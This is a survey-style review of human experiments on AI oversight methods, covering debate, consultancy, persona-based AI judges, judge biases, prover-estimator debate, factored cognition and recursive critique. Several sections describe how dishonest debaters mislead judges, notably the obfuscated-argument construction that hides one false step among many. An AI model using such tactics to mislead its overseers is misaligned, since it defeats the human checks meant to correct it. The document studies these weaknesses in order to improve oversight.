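The choice of judges seriously weakens the comparison. All 68 did consultancy first. The researchers then picked 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained themselves well. The debate judges were therefore more practised, and they may have been better at weighing arguments, though they didn't start out with better answers, judging by the similar Brier scores beforehand. These differences could account for some of debate's advantage. Assigning people at random to debate or consultancy would have avoided the problem, as would having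 half of them do debate first and keeping everyone for both.

The evidence on climate claims is harder to interpret. According to the abstract, debate had an advantage of 4 to 10 points among human judges across COVID-19 and climate claims, but according to an appendix, the climate trials used only AI judges. In addition, about four in five of the 184 climate claims were true, so a judge who called everything true would have scored nearly 80% unless the researchers balanced the claims they presented.

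### AI judges with borrowed beliefs

In their second study, Rahman and colleagues replaced the human judges with AI models. Some models judged without a persona, while others were given one copied from a real participant, including age, education, politics and answers to the COVID-19 survey. The debaters and most of the judges were GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

| Judge | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|
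| People | 70.1% |
| GPT-4o without a persona | 69.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, a smaller model, without a persona | 70.7% |
| GPT-4o with a persona unknown to the debaters | 77.3% |
| GPT-4o with a persona known to the debaters | 78.5% |

Debate beat consultancy for every type of judge, with the largest gap, 19 points, for the small Qwen model. Oddly, giving GPT-4o a persona with human beliefs made it more accurate than the people who held those beliefs, which suggests that the personas didn't reproduce how those people judge. In debate, persona judges and people gave the same verdict on 66.1% of claims. Because both were usually right, they would have agreed on about 61% even if their errors were independent. Without personas, the models agreed with people slightly more often, on 67.9% of claims.

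An AI judge with a persona may be a useful supervisor, as Rahman and colleagues hope, but it is a poor substitute for a human participant. It may recognise a claim about COVID-19 from its training data, regardless of the beliefs assigned to its persona. Researchers still have to recruit sceptical people to learn how they respond to debate.

### Speaking order and slanted arguments

Judges can also go wrong on questions they have no prior opinion about. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues asked 369 people to each judge one AI-written debate about a detective case. The judges had not read the story. One side accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect, and both used the same evidence.

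Judges were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. If about equal numbers saw each order, they were right about 52% of the time overall, which is close to chance. An experimenter who always let the true side speak first would have reported 63% and concluded that debate was working.

The gap may not be due to speaking order alone. Liu and colleagues used only four stories. The true side always spoke first in two of them and always second in the other two, so the order never changed within a story. If the culprits in the first pair were easier to spot, the same gap would appear. The difference is statistically significant (p < 0.001), but that calculation relies on the number of judges, and adding judges can't separate the effect of order from the effect of the story when there are only two stories of each kind.

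Speaking order may affect AI judges as well. Rahman and colleagues found that whether the correct debater spoke first affected GPT-4o's verdicts more than Qwen's. These results bear on another question in UK AISI's agenda, whether small changes to the input of an oversight procedure cause large changes in the verdict. UK AISI knew of no earlier experiments with people on this question. Researchers could easily test one such change by varying who speaks first.

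In most of the debates, Liu and colleagues also had one side argue in a slanted way, sometimes the true side and sometimes the false one. Slanted arguments shifted verdicts towards the side using them by 8.6 percentage points on average (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). Only 30% of judges correctly identified the slanted side afterwards. Those judges had chosen the slanted side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other judges.

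These results don't show that noticing the slant helps judges resist it. The researchers asked about slant only after the verdict, so as not to put judges on their guard, and judges who had already rejected a side for other reasons may have been readier to call it slanted. To learn whether noticing helps, an experimenter would have to warn some judges at random. The warned judges might also become suspicious of honest arguments, so the experiment should include debates without any slant.

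### Recruiting and preparing judges

Judges' beliefs matter for recruitment when they bear on the questions. If nearly everyone in the pool shares a misconception, recruiting more of them makes the result more precise but not more accurate. Recruiting equal numbers from each side of a disputed belief lets the experimenter compare the groups, as Rahman and colleagues did. Their survey to find 68 judges cost about $1,970, or $29 each, before anyone had judged a claim. A label like "sceptical" is rather coarse, since a person may distrust vaccines and still know that surgical masks filter better than cloth ones. The judge's first verdict on the claim itself is a better record of prior belief.

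Liu and colleagues cite research showing that trained courtroom judges have biases of their own, so recruiting professionals isn't an obvious solution. Removing inattentive participants makes more sense, provided the experimenter sets the rules beforehand and applies them equally to every condition. Liu and colleagues dropped 31 of 400 participants for failing a check on the story or reading faster than 400 words a minute. Such checks mainly reduce random error. They also leave a group that is more careful than many paid raters, so its accuracy may overstate the accuracy of ordinary human feedback.

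**Incentives.** In the detective study, participants received $4.50, plus $0.50 if they picked the true culprit. This rewards a correct verdict but gives no reason to report confidence honestly. A quadratic rule gives judges that reason by paying a share 1 − (*x* − *r*)² of the full bonus, where *r* is the judge's stated probability that the verdict is right and *x* is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. With a bonus of one dollar, a judge who is 60% sure can expect 76 cents by saying 60% and 60 cents by claiming certainty.

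Every judge in the detective study could earn the bonus, so the results don't show whether it improved accuracy. Paying for correct answers also requires an answer key, which real overseers mostly won't have, so accuracy that depends on such payments might not carry over to their work.

**Practice rounds.** Liu and colleagues also gave everyone a practice debate with immediate feedback, so again there was no comparison group without one. Feedback doesn't guarantee improvement. Bowman and colleagues told participants the right answer after every question, and they hardly got better. A practice round still helps make sure people understand the task, and several rounds would show whose confidence deserves extra weight, which is one of the ideas on UK AISI's list. The practice debates need the same balance as the real ones, because if the true side always opens, judges may learn to trust whoever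 speaks first.

Experimenters can balance the effect of speaking order by having the true side open for half of the judges on every question and the false side open for the rest. This requires two separate debates per question. Swapping the two columns of a finished transcript isn't enough, because later speeches answer earlier ones and the side that opens usually doesn't speak last. With both orders balanced, speaking order no longer favours either side in the average score. The difference between the two halves measures the effect of order, though measuring it well takes many questions.

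Balancing the speaking order keeps order effects from skewing the experiment's average, but it doesn't make individual judges less sensitive to order. A developer who trains a model on individual verdicts would still reward some debaters for going first. Showing the debate in each order to different judges and averaging their verdicts should cancel most of that reward, but it requires twice as much judging.

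**Checklists** come from the courtroom, and their use in debate is so far only a proposal. Liu and colleagues note that legal scholars have recommended checklists and the structured weighing of several factors to make judges rely less on intuition. They suggest that a debate judge could similarly assess the evidence, the logic and the replies to counterarguments before choosing a winner. They report that such measures have made different courtroom judges' decisions more alike, but judges who agree more closely may still share the same bias. A checklist that gives too much weight to something misleading could even add a new systematic error.

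Of the 242 participants in the detective study who explained their verdicts, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. A useful checklist might therefore direct judges to physical evidence. Focusing on it may have led participants to the culprit, or it may just have been more prominent in the easier stories. A fair test would give a checklist to randomly chosen judges and make the others wait equally long before answering, because the extra time might help on its own. If each judge also gave a verdict before opening the checklist, the experimenter could count how many wrong verdicts it corrected and how many right ones it made wrong.

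## Running debates between people

Once the questions and judges are ready, the experimenter must decide what the debaters and the judge may do and how to reward them. Michael and colleagues tested their procedure in pilot debates and gave reasons for most of their rules, so their procedure is a good example to follow from beginning to end.

### A session in order

At the start of a session, Michael and colleagues assigned sides at random instead of letting the debaters choose, because the experiment needs one debater to defend the correct answer and the other a wrong one. Random assignment also stops judges from learning that certain people usually argue for the truth. The software also prevented this by hiding the debaters' names until the end.

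The debaters then read the story. To save reading time, usually only two or three people read each story and debated several questions about it, while the others served as judges. Nobody judged two questions about the same story, because quotations from one debate could help them judge the next.

Before hearing any argument, the judge gives a probability for each answer. Both debaters then write their opening statements at the same time, so neither can frame the question first, and the dishonest debater has to invent an account without knowing what the honest one will argue. Later speeches alternate, which makes the exchange easier to follow. Dishonest debaters often took longer to write, so the judge receives both speeches of a round together and can't guess from the delay who is lying.

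Each speech could have up to 750 characters, or roughly 125 words. In the pilots, debaters didn't always use all the space when the limit was longer, and sometimes struggled to make a complete argument when it was shorter. A limit also keeps one side from winning just by writing more. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, found that judges became about 1.2 percentage points more likely to choose an answer for every ten extra words in its favour, and 4.2 points more likely for each extra quotation.

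Debaters could use up to 250 of the 750 characters for quotations that the software had verified. Without verification, a dishonest debater could make up a passage, and the judge would have only the debaters' conflicting claims to go on. An experimenter who wants to know how well judges follow reasoning may still prefer to forbid quotations, since a single good one can decide the debate.

Between rounds, the judge could question the debaters or tell them which points still needed an answer. Michael and colleagues introduced this after trying debates with a silent judge, where debaters kept returning to points because they couldn't tell whether they had dealt with them, and judges stayed confused about basic things that nobody thought to explain. Those debates also tended to end too early, because honest debaters knew the story so well that they overestimated how convincing they had been.

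The judge decided when to stop and received a score of log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*, where *p* is the final probability given to the correct answer and *t* is the number of times the judge asked for another round. A judge who asks for two more rounds and ends up 80% sure scores −0.42 if right and −2.42 if wrong, while one who says 50% immediately scores −1. As with the quadratic rule for paying judges, judges do best by reporting their real confidence, but this rule penalizes confident mistakes much more severely. A judge who expects another round to raise a well-founded 90% to 92% does better by continuing, because the expected gain is about 0.07 points and the penalty is 0.05.

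Each debater's score was log₂ of the probability that the judge finally assigned to their answer. This rewarded debaters for winning rather than for honesty, as debate training would reward an AI system. Debaters lost no points for extra rounds, because a penalty might have led a debater who expected to lose to give up to save points. Scores counted towards leaderboards but earned no money, and judges were paid by the hour regardless of how well they did.

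Parrish and colleagues paid for results. Judges earned $0.15 per question, plus $0.40 if they were right. Writers earned $0.10 each time a judge chose a correct answer they had defended and $0.50 each time a judge chose a wrong answer they had defended, because it is harder to argue well for a wrong answer. The higher rate was a sensible way to encourage more convincing arguments for wrong answers.

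Michael and colleagues wanted everyone to get as close as possible to the best strategy, so they revealed the answer after each debate, and the group later met to discuss debates that had gone wrong.

### Two studies in which arguments didn't help

The single-turn study tested a form of debate with one argument for each answer and no replies. Fourteen freelance writers read QuALITY stories and wrote the arguments. The judges were 194 online workers, who had 90 seconds per question and could look at the story. In one condition they had only the story, in another they also had up to three quotations supporting each answer, and in the last they had the arguments as well.

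About half of the questions had a wrong answer that had tempted both hurried and unhurried readers in earlier tests. On these questions, judges were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% with quotations, and 71.7% with quotations and arguments. The three conditions ranked in the same order on the other questions. In a survey of 91 judges, 21 said they had ignored the arguments because they didn't trust them. These judges were no more or less accurate than the rest.

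The writers had worked separately, so neither argument answered the other. For the follow-up, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, hired ten writers to rebut the existing arguments. The judges were the better half of a group of 32. They had up to five minutes for each judgement, again with access to the story, and could abstain. At first the payment rule made abstaining worthwhile for anyone less than 60% sure, and later for anyone less than 75% sure. These were the results after the rebuttals:

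| What judges saw besides the story | Abstain if below | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quotations | 60% | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% |
| Quotations, arguments and rebuttals | 60% | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% |
| Quotations | 75% | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% |
| Quotations, arguments and rebuttals | 75% | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% |

Arguments made no statistically significant difference under either rule. The stricter rule reduced the number of wrong verdicts, but only because more judges declined to give a verdict.

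### The physics debates at OpenAI

A team at OpenAI had already found in 2019 that debates between people could go badly. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues (2020) explain in *Writeup* that they chose puzzles from the book *Thinking Physics*, which need little mathematics but easily mislead people. One puzzle is about what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. The level stays the same, because a floating object displaces its own weight of water and the air weighs almost nothing.

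The team wanted judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes with the debate. They chose this target over a statistical comparison with a baseline because it was quicker to check and because they wanted to find a clear, systematic advantage for honesty. Their early free-text debates didn't work reliably, even when capable, motivated judges spent about an hour on them and could question the debaters. The team's account describes how debates failed but not how often.

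Dishonest debaters dodged questions, pretended not to understand them, or asked their own to change the subject. They could also frame the problem misleadingly, so that each statement was true within that frame. The team responded by making the debates more structured. Each debater made a few short claims, the opponent objected to some, and the next round dealt with just one of the disputed claims. The judge decided the whole debate on the last and narrowest dispute.

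This made ambiguity a bigger problem. In a related puzzle about an iceberg with trapped air, a dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg's displacement increases and water spills over. If "the iceberg" means the ice and the trapped air together, its displacement doesn't increase. If it means only the ice, its displacement increases, but the ice only takes up room that the air used to fill, so nothing spills. The debater could use whichever meaning suited the current objection, and the honest side had only 250 characters to explain the trick.

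The remedy was cross-examination, which let a debater question a copy of the opponent from when the opponent made the claim, before knowing which part would be attacked. The opponent then had to commit to one meaning or contradict themselves in front of the judge. In the mathematical version of debate, cross-examination extends the solvable problems from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that allows exponentially long proofs. People can't be copied, so in one version for human debaters, a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate answered instead.

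The judges also needed more careful selection. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) report that online workers often judged poorly, apparently in part because they were inattentive or bad at critical reasoning. The researchers then accepted only people who answered all five questions on a reasoning test correctly and got at least one easy physics question wrong. The second condition preserved the knowledge gap.

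### Debate against consultancy

The debaters and judges in the 2023 experiment were 19 people connected with New York University, including 12 undergraduates from its debate team and six of the researchers. They completed 154 debates and 96 consultancies with human experts. Judges were right in 84% of the debates and 74% of the consultancies (*p* = 0.04). Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4.0 for consultancies.

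Dishonest consultants deceived the judge 40% of the time, less than the 50% expected if the judge had simply guessed. Refusing to speak would not have forced the judge to guess, because an honest consultant has no reason to stay silent and a refusal would therefore reveal the dishonesty. Consultants did better by appearing helpful, for example by calmly claiming that the story contained no evidence for the other answer.

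Michael and colleagues examined every wrong verdict, about 25 in each condition. In 52% of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In 46% of the debates that did, the honest debater had left out important evidence. They infer that more skilled experts would make debate better and consultancy worse. The prediction about debate is less certain, because dishonest debaters would improve too.

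The judges' scores are less impressive than their accuracy. They averaged −0.89 in debates and −1.24 in consultancies, when answering 50% immediately would have scored −1. A judge who always said 84% and was right 84% of the time would have averaged −0.63 before the penalty for extra rounds, which was only about 0.1. Most of the remaining shortfall came from overconfidence. When judges in human debates were at least 95% sure, they were right 88% of the time.

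The comparison also wasn't fully controlled. Michael and colleagues began collecting debates in February 2023 but developed the consultancy condition only in June, so participants had more practice at judging debates. The difference was barely significant (*p* = 0.049) after controlling for the judge's identity, and this control doesn't remove the effect of practice.

### Why the results differ

Parrish and colleagues gave judges quotations for both answers and tested whether adding arguments helped. Michael and colleagues compared two opposed debaters with one consultant. No judge in their experiment saw both sides' quotations without the arguments, so debate may have helped largely because it brought out evidence for each answer. If so, the null results and the positive one are compatible. Consultants quoted slightly more text per round than the two debaters together, but a dishonest consultant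 would choose quotations that favoured the wrong answer.

Michael and colleagues suggest other reasons, including the length of the debates. In studies that varied length, an extra round made little difference. In the two-turn study, accuracy under the 60% rule was 72.8% after the first arguments and 72.2% after the rebuttals. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) likewise found equal accuracy after one and two turns, though with AI debaters. The 2023 debates weren't much longer, averaging 2.7 rounds. But their length wasn't fixed, so a debater always had to allow for another reply, which may have discouraged lying. None of these studies compared open-ended debates with fixed-length ones.

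The size of the knowledge gap is a plausible explanation, but the studies didn't test it directly. Judges who could search the story were already right about two thirds of the time without help, so arguments had less room to improve their accuracy. In the single-turn study's pilots, raising the time limit from 60 to 120 seconds had little effect on judges who saw arguments. But this changed only how long judges could look at the story, not whether they could see it.

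The evidence that letting judges ask questions helps is informal. Michael and colleagues found debates more confusing when judges couldn't ask questions, but only in pilots. At OpenAI, judges who could ask questions still didn't judge reliably, so questions alone aren't enough, at least in physics.

The 2023 experiment also used the AI model GPT-4 as a debater and consultant, so debater skill varied somewhat. Judges were right in 78% of GPT-4's debates and 80% of its consultancies. They were more accurate in human experts' debates and less accurate in their consultancies, as one would expect if skill matters. But neither difference was statistically significant, and GPT-4 had other weaknesses, such as repeating the same quotations. Newer models may do better. Carro and colleagues report that human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debates written by Claude Opus 4.5. Weak writing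 doesn't obviously explain the earlier null results, since raters gave the arguments in the two-turn study more than 7 out of 10 on average.

The judges also differed. Parrish and colleagues mostly used online workers who judged alone, while Michael and colleagues used a small group who both debated and judged for months and discussed their mistakes. No one separated the effect of this experience from that of the debate format.

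### Whether 84% is a good result

Soon after the 2023 paper appeared, a reader argued in an online discussion that it presented a negative result as a positive one. The reader pointed out that only one of the main accuracy comparisons was significant, at *p* = 0.04, and doubted that the researchers had corrected for multiple comparisons.

Julian Michael, the first author, replied that he sincerely considered the result positive. He wrote that his team hadn't made the correction but had expected a difference specifically between human debate and human consultancy. He also said an experiment like this might miss a real benefit because each human debate took about two hours of people's time, which kept the sample small. In addition, the knowledge gap was small, and a persistent judge could often expose a lying consultant. Several of the same researchers had published the two null results, which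 counts against the critic's suggestion that academics present every result as a success.

Another author added that the two of them had judged 36 human debates without a mistake, and guessed that more careful judges could raise accuracy to at least 90%. That means the other judges were right in just under 80% of their debates. The two who made no mistakes also knew what the experiment was meant to show, although they didn't know which side was lying.

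The critic is right that the evidence is thin. A rough 95% interval for the difference between debate and consultancy runs from about 0 to 21 percentage points. Michael's defence is strongest on the question of whether adding an opponent helps, which it probably does. It is harder to show that debate is reliable enough to train an AI system, and 84% accuracy falls short of the target the OpenAI team had set. Part of the shortfall comes from the questions, some of which the debaters considered ambiguous or wrongly marked. Michael and colleagues estimate that even perfect judging would have scored only about 92.5%.

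### Obfuscated arguments

The physics debates showed that a dishonest debater can make a long argument that contains a mistake without either side knowing where it is. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and better judges may not solve it.

They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number made by multiplying two large primes. In a slightly adapted version of their example, a dishonest debater says the number is prime. If it weren't, it would have a prime factor no larger than its square root, so the debater splits the numbers up to the square root into 1,000 ranges, chosen so that a factor is equally likely to be in any of them, and claims that each range contains none. Exactly one of these claims is false.

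The honest debater can use a standard test to show that the number isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal the factors, so the honest debater knows that one claim is false but can't say which. If the debate moves on to a single claim, there is a 99.9% chance that it is true and the dishonest debater wins. A judge who picked claims at random would have to check 950 of them to have a 95% chance of finding the false one. The dishonest debater can also say that the honest proof must contain a mistake somewhere too.

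Barnes and Christiano admit that a judge might notice that this particular argument looks strange, but they also give a general method for defending a false claim *F*. The debater chooses a statement *A* that is about 50% likely to be true, then asserts both "*A*" and "if *A*, then *F*". If *A* is false, the first assertion is false, and if *A* is true, the second is. The debater can split each assertion again in a similar way, so that exactly one of four is false, then one of eight, and one of 1,024 after ten rounds. Each split halves the chance that any particular assertion is the false one.

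As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, someone could build an obfuscated argument for every physics question they had studied, and it would look much like an honest one. Honest arguments were also long, some with more than 20 steps before they were anywhere near complete, and judges often had to be at least 99% sure about a step to side with the honest debater. They hadn't systematically tested whether other physics experts could find the flaws in obfuscated arguments, so it isn't clear how hard the flaws are to find. Michael and colleagues didn't find obfuscation to be a significant problem in their debates about stories, where a quotation could often settle a dispute.

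### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a protocol in which the honest side doesn't have to find the flaw. One debater, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller ones, and the other, the estimator, only assigns a probability to each. The prover then has to choose one of the smaller claims and say whether its probability is too high or too low. The debate continues with that claim until it reaches a question simple enough for a person to judge.

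In the RSA example, the estimator can say that the number is almost certainly not prime and still give each of the 1,000 claims a probability of 99.9%. The prover doesn't know where the factor is either, so she can't reliably tell which estimate to challenge and therefore gains nothing on average by lying. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can always find estimates good enough to ensure this, with effort comparable to the prover's.

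The protocol also rejects some true arguments. Suppose an honest prover's conclusion depends on all of 1,000 claims being true. If the estimator gives each claim a probability of 100%, the conclusion is certain, but at 99.9% each, it could be almost certainly false. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument stable if small changes like this can't greatly change the probability of its conclusion. An honest prover is guaranteed to win only if her argument is stable. In software, she might provide enough tests that the case for the program survives some doubt about any one of them. A dishonest prover loses on average whether or not the argument is stable.

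Stability was hard to define correctly. The June 2025 version of the paper, by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, had an error in its main theorem. Three researchers who later joined as authors found and fixed the error, and the revised paper appeared in July 2026.

The proof also makes the strong assumption that human judgement is an oracle, a function that instantly answers any question with a fixed yes or no, and that these answers are the ground truth. Real judges may answer the same question differently when its wording changes. Stability allows for small errors in the estimator's probabilities, but if people consistently get some kind of simple question wrong, a dishonest prover could steer the debate towards such questions. Stability may also be hard for people to assess. An argument can be stable because it rests on many independent pieces of evidence, but then somebody has to judge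 whether they are independent.

Researchers could test the assumption about simple questions without running a whole debate. They could take the small questions that such debates would end on, ask several people each one in different wordings, and count how often the answers are correct and how often they change with the wording.

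## Splitting one judgement among several people

Like a prover-estimator debate, amplification relies on questions simple enough for one person to answer. Factored cognition is the practice of dividing mental work into such questions. It depends on self-contained tasks, which *Solving Math Problems by Relay* (Goldhaber and Evans, 2020) defines as tasks a person can do without knowing what they are for. For example, someone could solve part of a hard physics problem without knowing that it had anything to do with physics. In ordinary teamwork, by contrast, colleagues usually know what the whole project is.

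In experiments, people stand in for the AI copies, and each person has only a few minutes to work or can read only a few hundred characters.

### A small question tree

Take again the dinner party at which someone empties the safe. Nobody may read more than a few pages of the story, and one worker has to decide whether the nephew is telling the truth about his evening. The questions and answers might look like this:

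- Is the nephew telling the truth about his evening? *No.*
  - What does he say he was doing? *Listening to a concert on a plug-in radio until 8:40.*
  - Did the house have electricity until 8:40? *No, not after 8:15.*
    - When did the power fail? *At 8:15.*
    - Did it come back before 8:40? *No.*

The worker at the top first asks what the nephew says, and a second worker finds the answer in his interview. The first worker learns about the radio from this answer, so only then can she ask about the electricity. A third worker splits that question between two people who have the pages about the power cut, combines their replies and passes the result back to the first worker. Together, the five people show that the nephew lied, though none of them has read the whole story.

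This could easily have gone wrong. If the second worker had shortened the reply to "listening to a concert until 8:40", leaving out the radio, nobody would have asked about electricity. Even with the full reply, the worker at the top has to think of a power cut that no one has mentioned to her. She might instead ask whether a concert was on that evening and get a true answer that doesn't help.

### Trees and relays

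Ought (2018) tried such trees in seven one-hour online sessions, each with seven to ten people from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organisations. Participants mostly answered reading questions from the SAT, an American college entrance test, and usually had 90 seconds for each piece of work. A question that takes one person five to ten minutes took the group at least one to two hours, so participants finished only a few questions.

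Ought concluded that the time limit made people frantic and that a limit on how much text each worker could read and write, for instance 400 characters, would be better. It also added "oracles", people with full information who answer the less interesting subquestions so that the others can work on the difficult ones. Ought was confident that the participants could learn to answer SAT questions reliably with more practice and time. But it described the sessions as exploratory and thought they probably hadn't reached the hard part of the problem.

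In the relay trials, people worked in sequence instead of in a tree. Between September and November 2018, 103 programmers volunteered to work on problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles solved by writing code. One puzzle is to find how many ways 100 can be written as a sum of at least two positive integers. Each player had ten minutes with a shared document for notes and a shared code editor, and then a new player took over. The relay ended when someone found the right answer, which could be confirmed on the website.

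The players started 40 problems, spent 48 hours on them and solved four. Goldhaber and Evans estimate that one of their players working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem. The relays spent 72 minutes per problem on average, so splitting the work seems to have been inefficient. But the time was spread unevenly, and only 25 problems passed through more than five players. Nobody solved the same problems alone for comparison, and Ought noted that some players couldn't have done so. The data therefore support the write-up's later conclusion that relay with inexperienced players is "probably" less efficient than working alone, but not its unqualified opening claim that relay was less efficient.

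The longest relay had 41 players and took nearly seven hours. One faulty line of code remained at the end because the program was too big for anyone to find the mistake in ten minutes. One participant later described opening a ten-page document and spending the whole turn reading it. They made the most progress when the notes gave a clear next step that didn't require understanding the whole problem, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Finding a bug was harder to hand over because it often required understanding both the problem and the code.

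Relay players could read everything the players before them had written, if they had time. The trials therefore tested how well people hand over unfinished work more than whether they can divide it into self-contained questions. In the online discussion of the write-up, Goldhaber said the experiment hadn't been very informative about factored cognition, because the problems, the teams or the software could each have caused the poor results.

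### Splitting up the checking

In March 2019, Ought switched from asking people to produce answers in pieces to asking them to check answers in pieces. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) explains that checking is often easier than solving, as with a sudoku, and that if an expert or an AI system can already answer a question, there is no need to rebuild the answer from fragments. It adds that trees for producing answers had become extremely large.

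The new set-up combined amplification with debate. A judge had to decide what a music critic thought of an album but could read only 650 characters, much less than the whole review. Two experts had read all of it and proposed different answers. One was honest and the other was trying to deceive the judge. The judge could ask them up to six questions. Each question went to a new judge, who had to choose between the experts' two replies and could ask questions in the same way. This continued until a judge could decide without asking any. The experts couldn't misquote the review.

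These trees also grew too large. One ran for more than two months, with 22 participants and 42 subquestions, and never produced a verdict on the top-level question. Ought then had the two experts agree on a single branch to explore and concede the rest, which made the procedure more like an ordinary debate. Ought had also hoped players would discover good strategies by trying to win. They found some, but many worked only for music reviews under those rules, so Ought decided to have its own staff design strategies and test them on smaller trees.

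*Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Ought, 2020) describes the resulting experiment. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was at least 90% likely to be true or at least 90% likely to be false, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations." The expert then wrote supporting subclaims and found quotations to back each one. A second expert added quotations meant to undermine each step.

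Each judge saw one step without the others. Some judged how likely a subclaim was, given the quotations, and others judged how likely the main claim was, assuming all the subclaims were true. At least four people judged each step, and Ought accepted a claim only if all its steps passed. The analysis covers 2,722 judgements on 49 claims, about half of which were true.

For comparison, some judges saw only the claim, and others saw the claim with quotations but no subclaims. These are the results when Ought chose the pass mark for each condition to accept as many true claims as possible while keeping more than 80% of accepted claims true:

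| What judges had to go on | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| Quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| Subclaims and quotations, one step each | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

Rejecting every claim would have been about 51% accurate. Ought concluded that judging step by step can separate some good arguments from bad ones, but that the method is brittle. Judges disagreed widely about the same step and tended to believe what they read, giving most false claims more than a 50% chance of being true. The best rule for the full trees therefore accepted a claim only if one of the most sceptical judges of each step gave that step more than a 23% chance of being true. With a rule that used the median judge and a 75% threshold, accuracy fell from 69% to 55%. Ought chose the rules after seeing the data, so the 69%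 figure is probably too optimistic.

The results also don't establish that subclaims helped. The gap between 65% and 69% is small, and judges of the main claim could read up to 600 characters, while those in the quotations-only condition could read 400. Ought's staff wrote the claims and the trees, with instructions to pick claims that suited trees of this size. No judge saw a whole tree at once, so the experiment couldn't measure how much splitting the judgement reduced accuracy.

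### How errors add up

A procedure that needs every step to be right can fail often even when each worker is good. If ten workers are each right 95% of the time, all ten are right 0.95¹⁰ of the time, or about 60%. If someone then checks every step, corrects 80% of the errors, and introduces no new ones, the error rate per step falls from 5% to 1%, and all ten steps are right 0.99¹⁰ of the time, or about 90%.

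Similar arithmetic may explain why Ought's method rejected so many true claims. The trees had 4.2 steps on average. If the steps were independent and judges passed 81% of those supporting true claims, they would accept about 41% of true claims, close to the 42% that Ought found. A longer tree gives judges more chances to catch a false claim but also to reject a true one.

The calculation assumes that errors in different steps are independent. Real errors often occur together, for instance when several workers misread the same ambiguous word, and this can raise the chance that all ten steps are right. If the ten steps always fail together or not at all, all ten are right 95% of the time. If no two errors ever occur in the same tree, the figure is 50%.

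Checking helps much less when the checker makes the same mistakes as the workers. Suppose half of the errors come from a shared misconception that the checker never notices, and the checker catches 80% of the rest. The error rate per step then falls only to 3%, and all ten steps are right 74% of the time. A checker who catches 80% of all errors but wrongly changes 2% of the right answers does about as well, at 75%. Experimenters should therefore measure both the share of errors a checker catches and the share of right answers the checker wrongly changes, rather than just count the errors found.

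Splitting a judgement among several people can fail when someone is trying to deceive them. A dishonest expert can put the false step where people are most likely to accept it, and in an obfuscated argument even the honest side may not know where the false step is. Asking several people about each step reduces careless mistakes, but their majority verdicts on logically connected claims may contradict one another.

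A wrong step doesn't always lead to a wrong final answer. It may concern something unimportant, or the person combining the replies may notice that they don't fit together. But that person needs enough of the context to notice, and splitting the judgement takes that context away.

### Judging a critique of a critique

One way to keep the context is to give each reviewer all the earlier work. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, had people check each other's work in layers. At the first level, a person reads two other people's answers with their reasoning, writes a critique and chooses an answer. At the second, another person reads the two answers and two such critiques, then also writes a critique and chooses an answer. They hypothesize that each level is easier than the one below. For example, a mathematical proof may be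 hard to review, but a critique of it may be easier because the critic has already picked out the steps that matter.

The participants were 32 university graduates, most of whom had worked full-time labelling data. They answered multiple-choice questions in English, Chinese, mathematics and two kinds of reasoning. Accuracy rose at each level on all five tasks. In mathematics, it was 66% for people answering alone, 83% for first-level critiques and 91% for second-level ones. Confidence was also higher at the second level than for people answering alone, and on four of the five tasks people took less time, although they had more to read.

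A second-level critique uses the work of five people, so it should do better than one person's answer. Wen and colleagues therefore also compared it with majority votes that took about the same effort. In mathematics, a vote of five separate answers was right 82% of the time, and a vote of several first-level critiques was right 87% of the time. Across the five tasks, the second-level critique scored 0 to 4 percentage points higher than the better of the two votes, a difference of fewer than three of the 64 questions in each task. They tried a third level on two tasks, and it beat the best vote by 4 points in English and 3 in mathematics. Most of the improvement over a single answer could therefore have come from voting.

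It's also unclear whether judging a critique became easier in the sense that matters for oversight. People at every level answered the original question and could see all the earlier work. Someone who reads two solutions and two reviews has more help than someone starting from scratch, but may still be unable to judge a critique of something they don't understand.

Wen and colleagues came closer to testing this with harder questions that AI models answered better than the participants did. The models were two versions of Qwen2.5, with 7 and 72 billion parameters. They wrote the answers and the lower-level critiques, and a person made the final judgement. These are the percentages of correct human answers:

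| Questions and model | Alone | First level | Second level | Third level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 7 billion | 43.8 | 53.1 | 56.3 | 54.7 |
| Mathematics, 72 billion | 43.8 | 68.8 | 70.3 | 65.6 |
| English, 7 billion | 34.4 | 59.4 | 67.2 | 64.1 |
| English, 72 billion | 34.4 | 67.2 | 64.1 | 71.9 |

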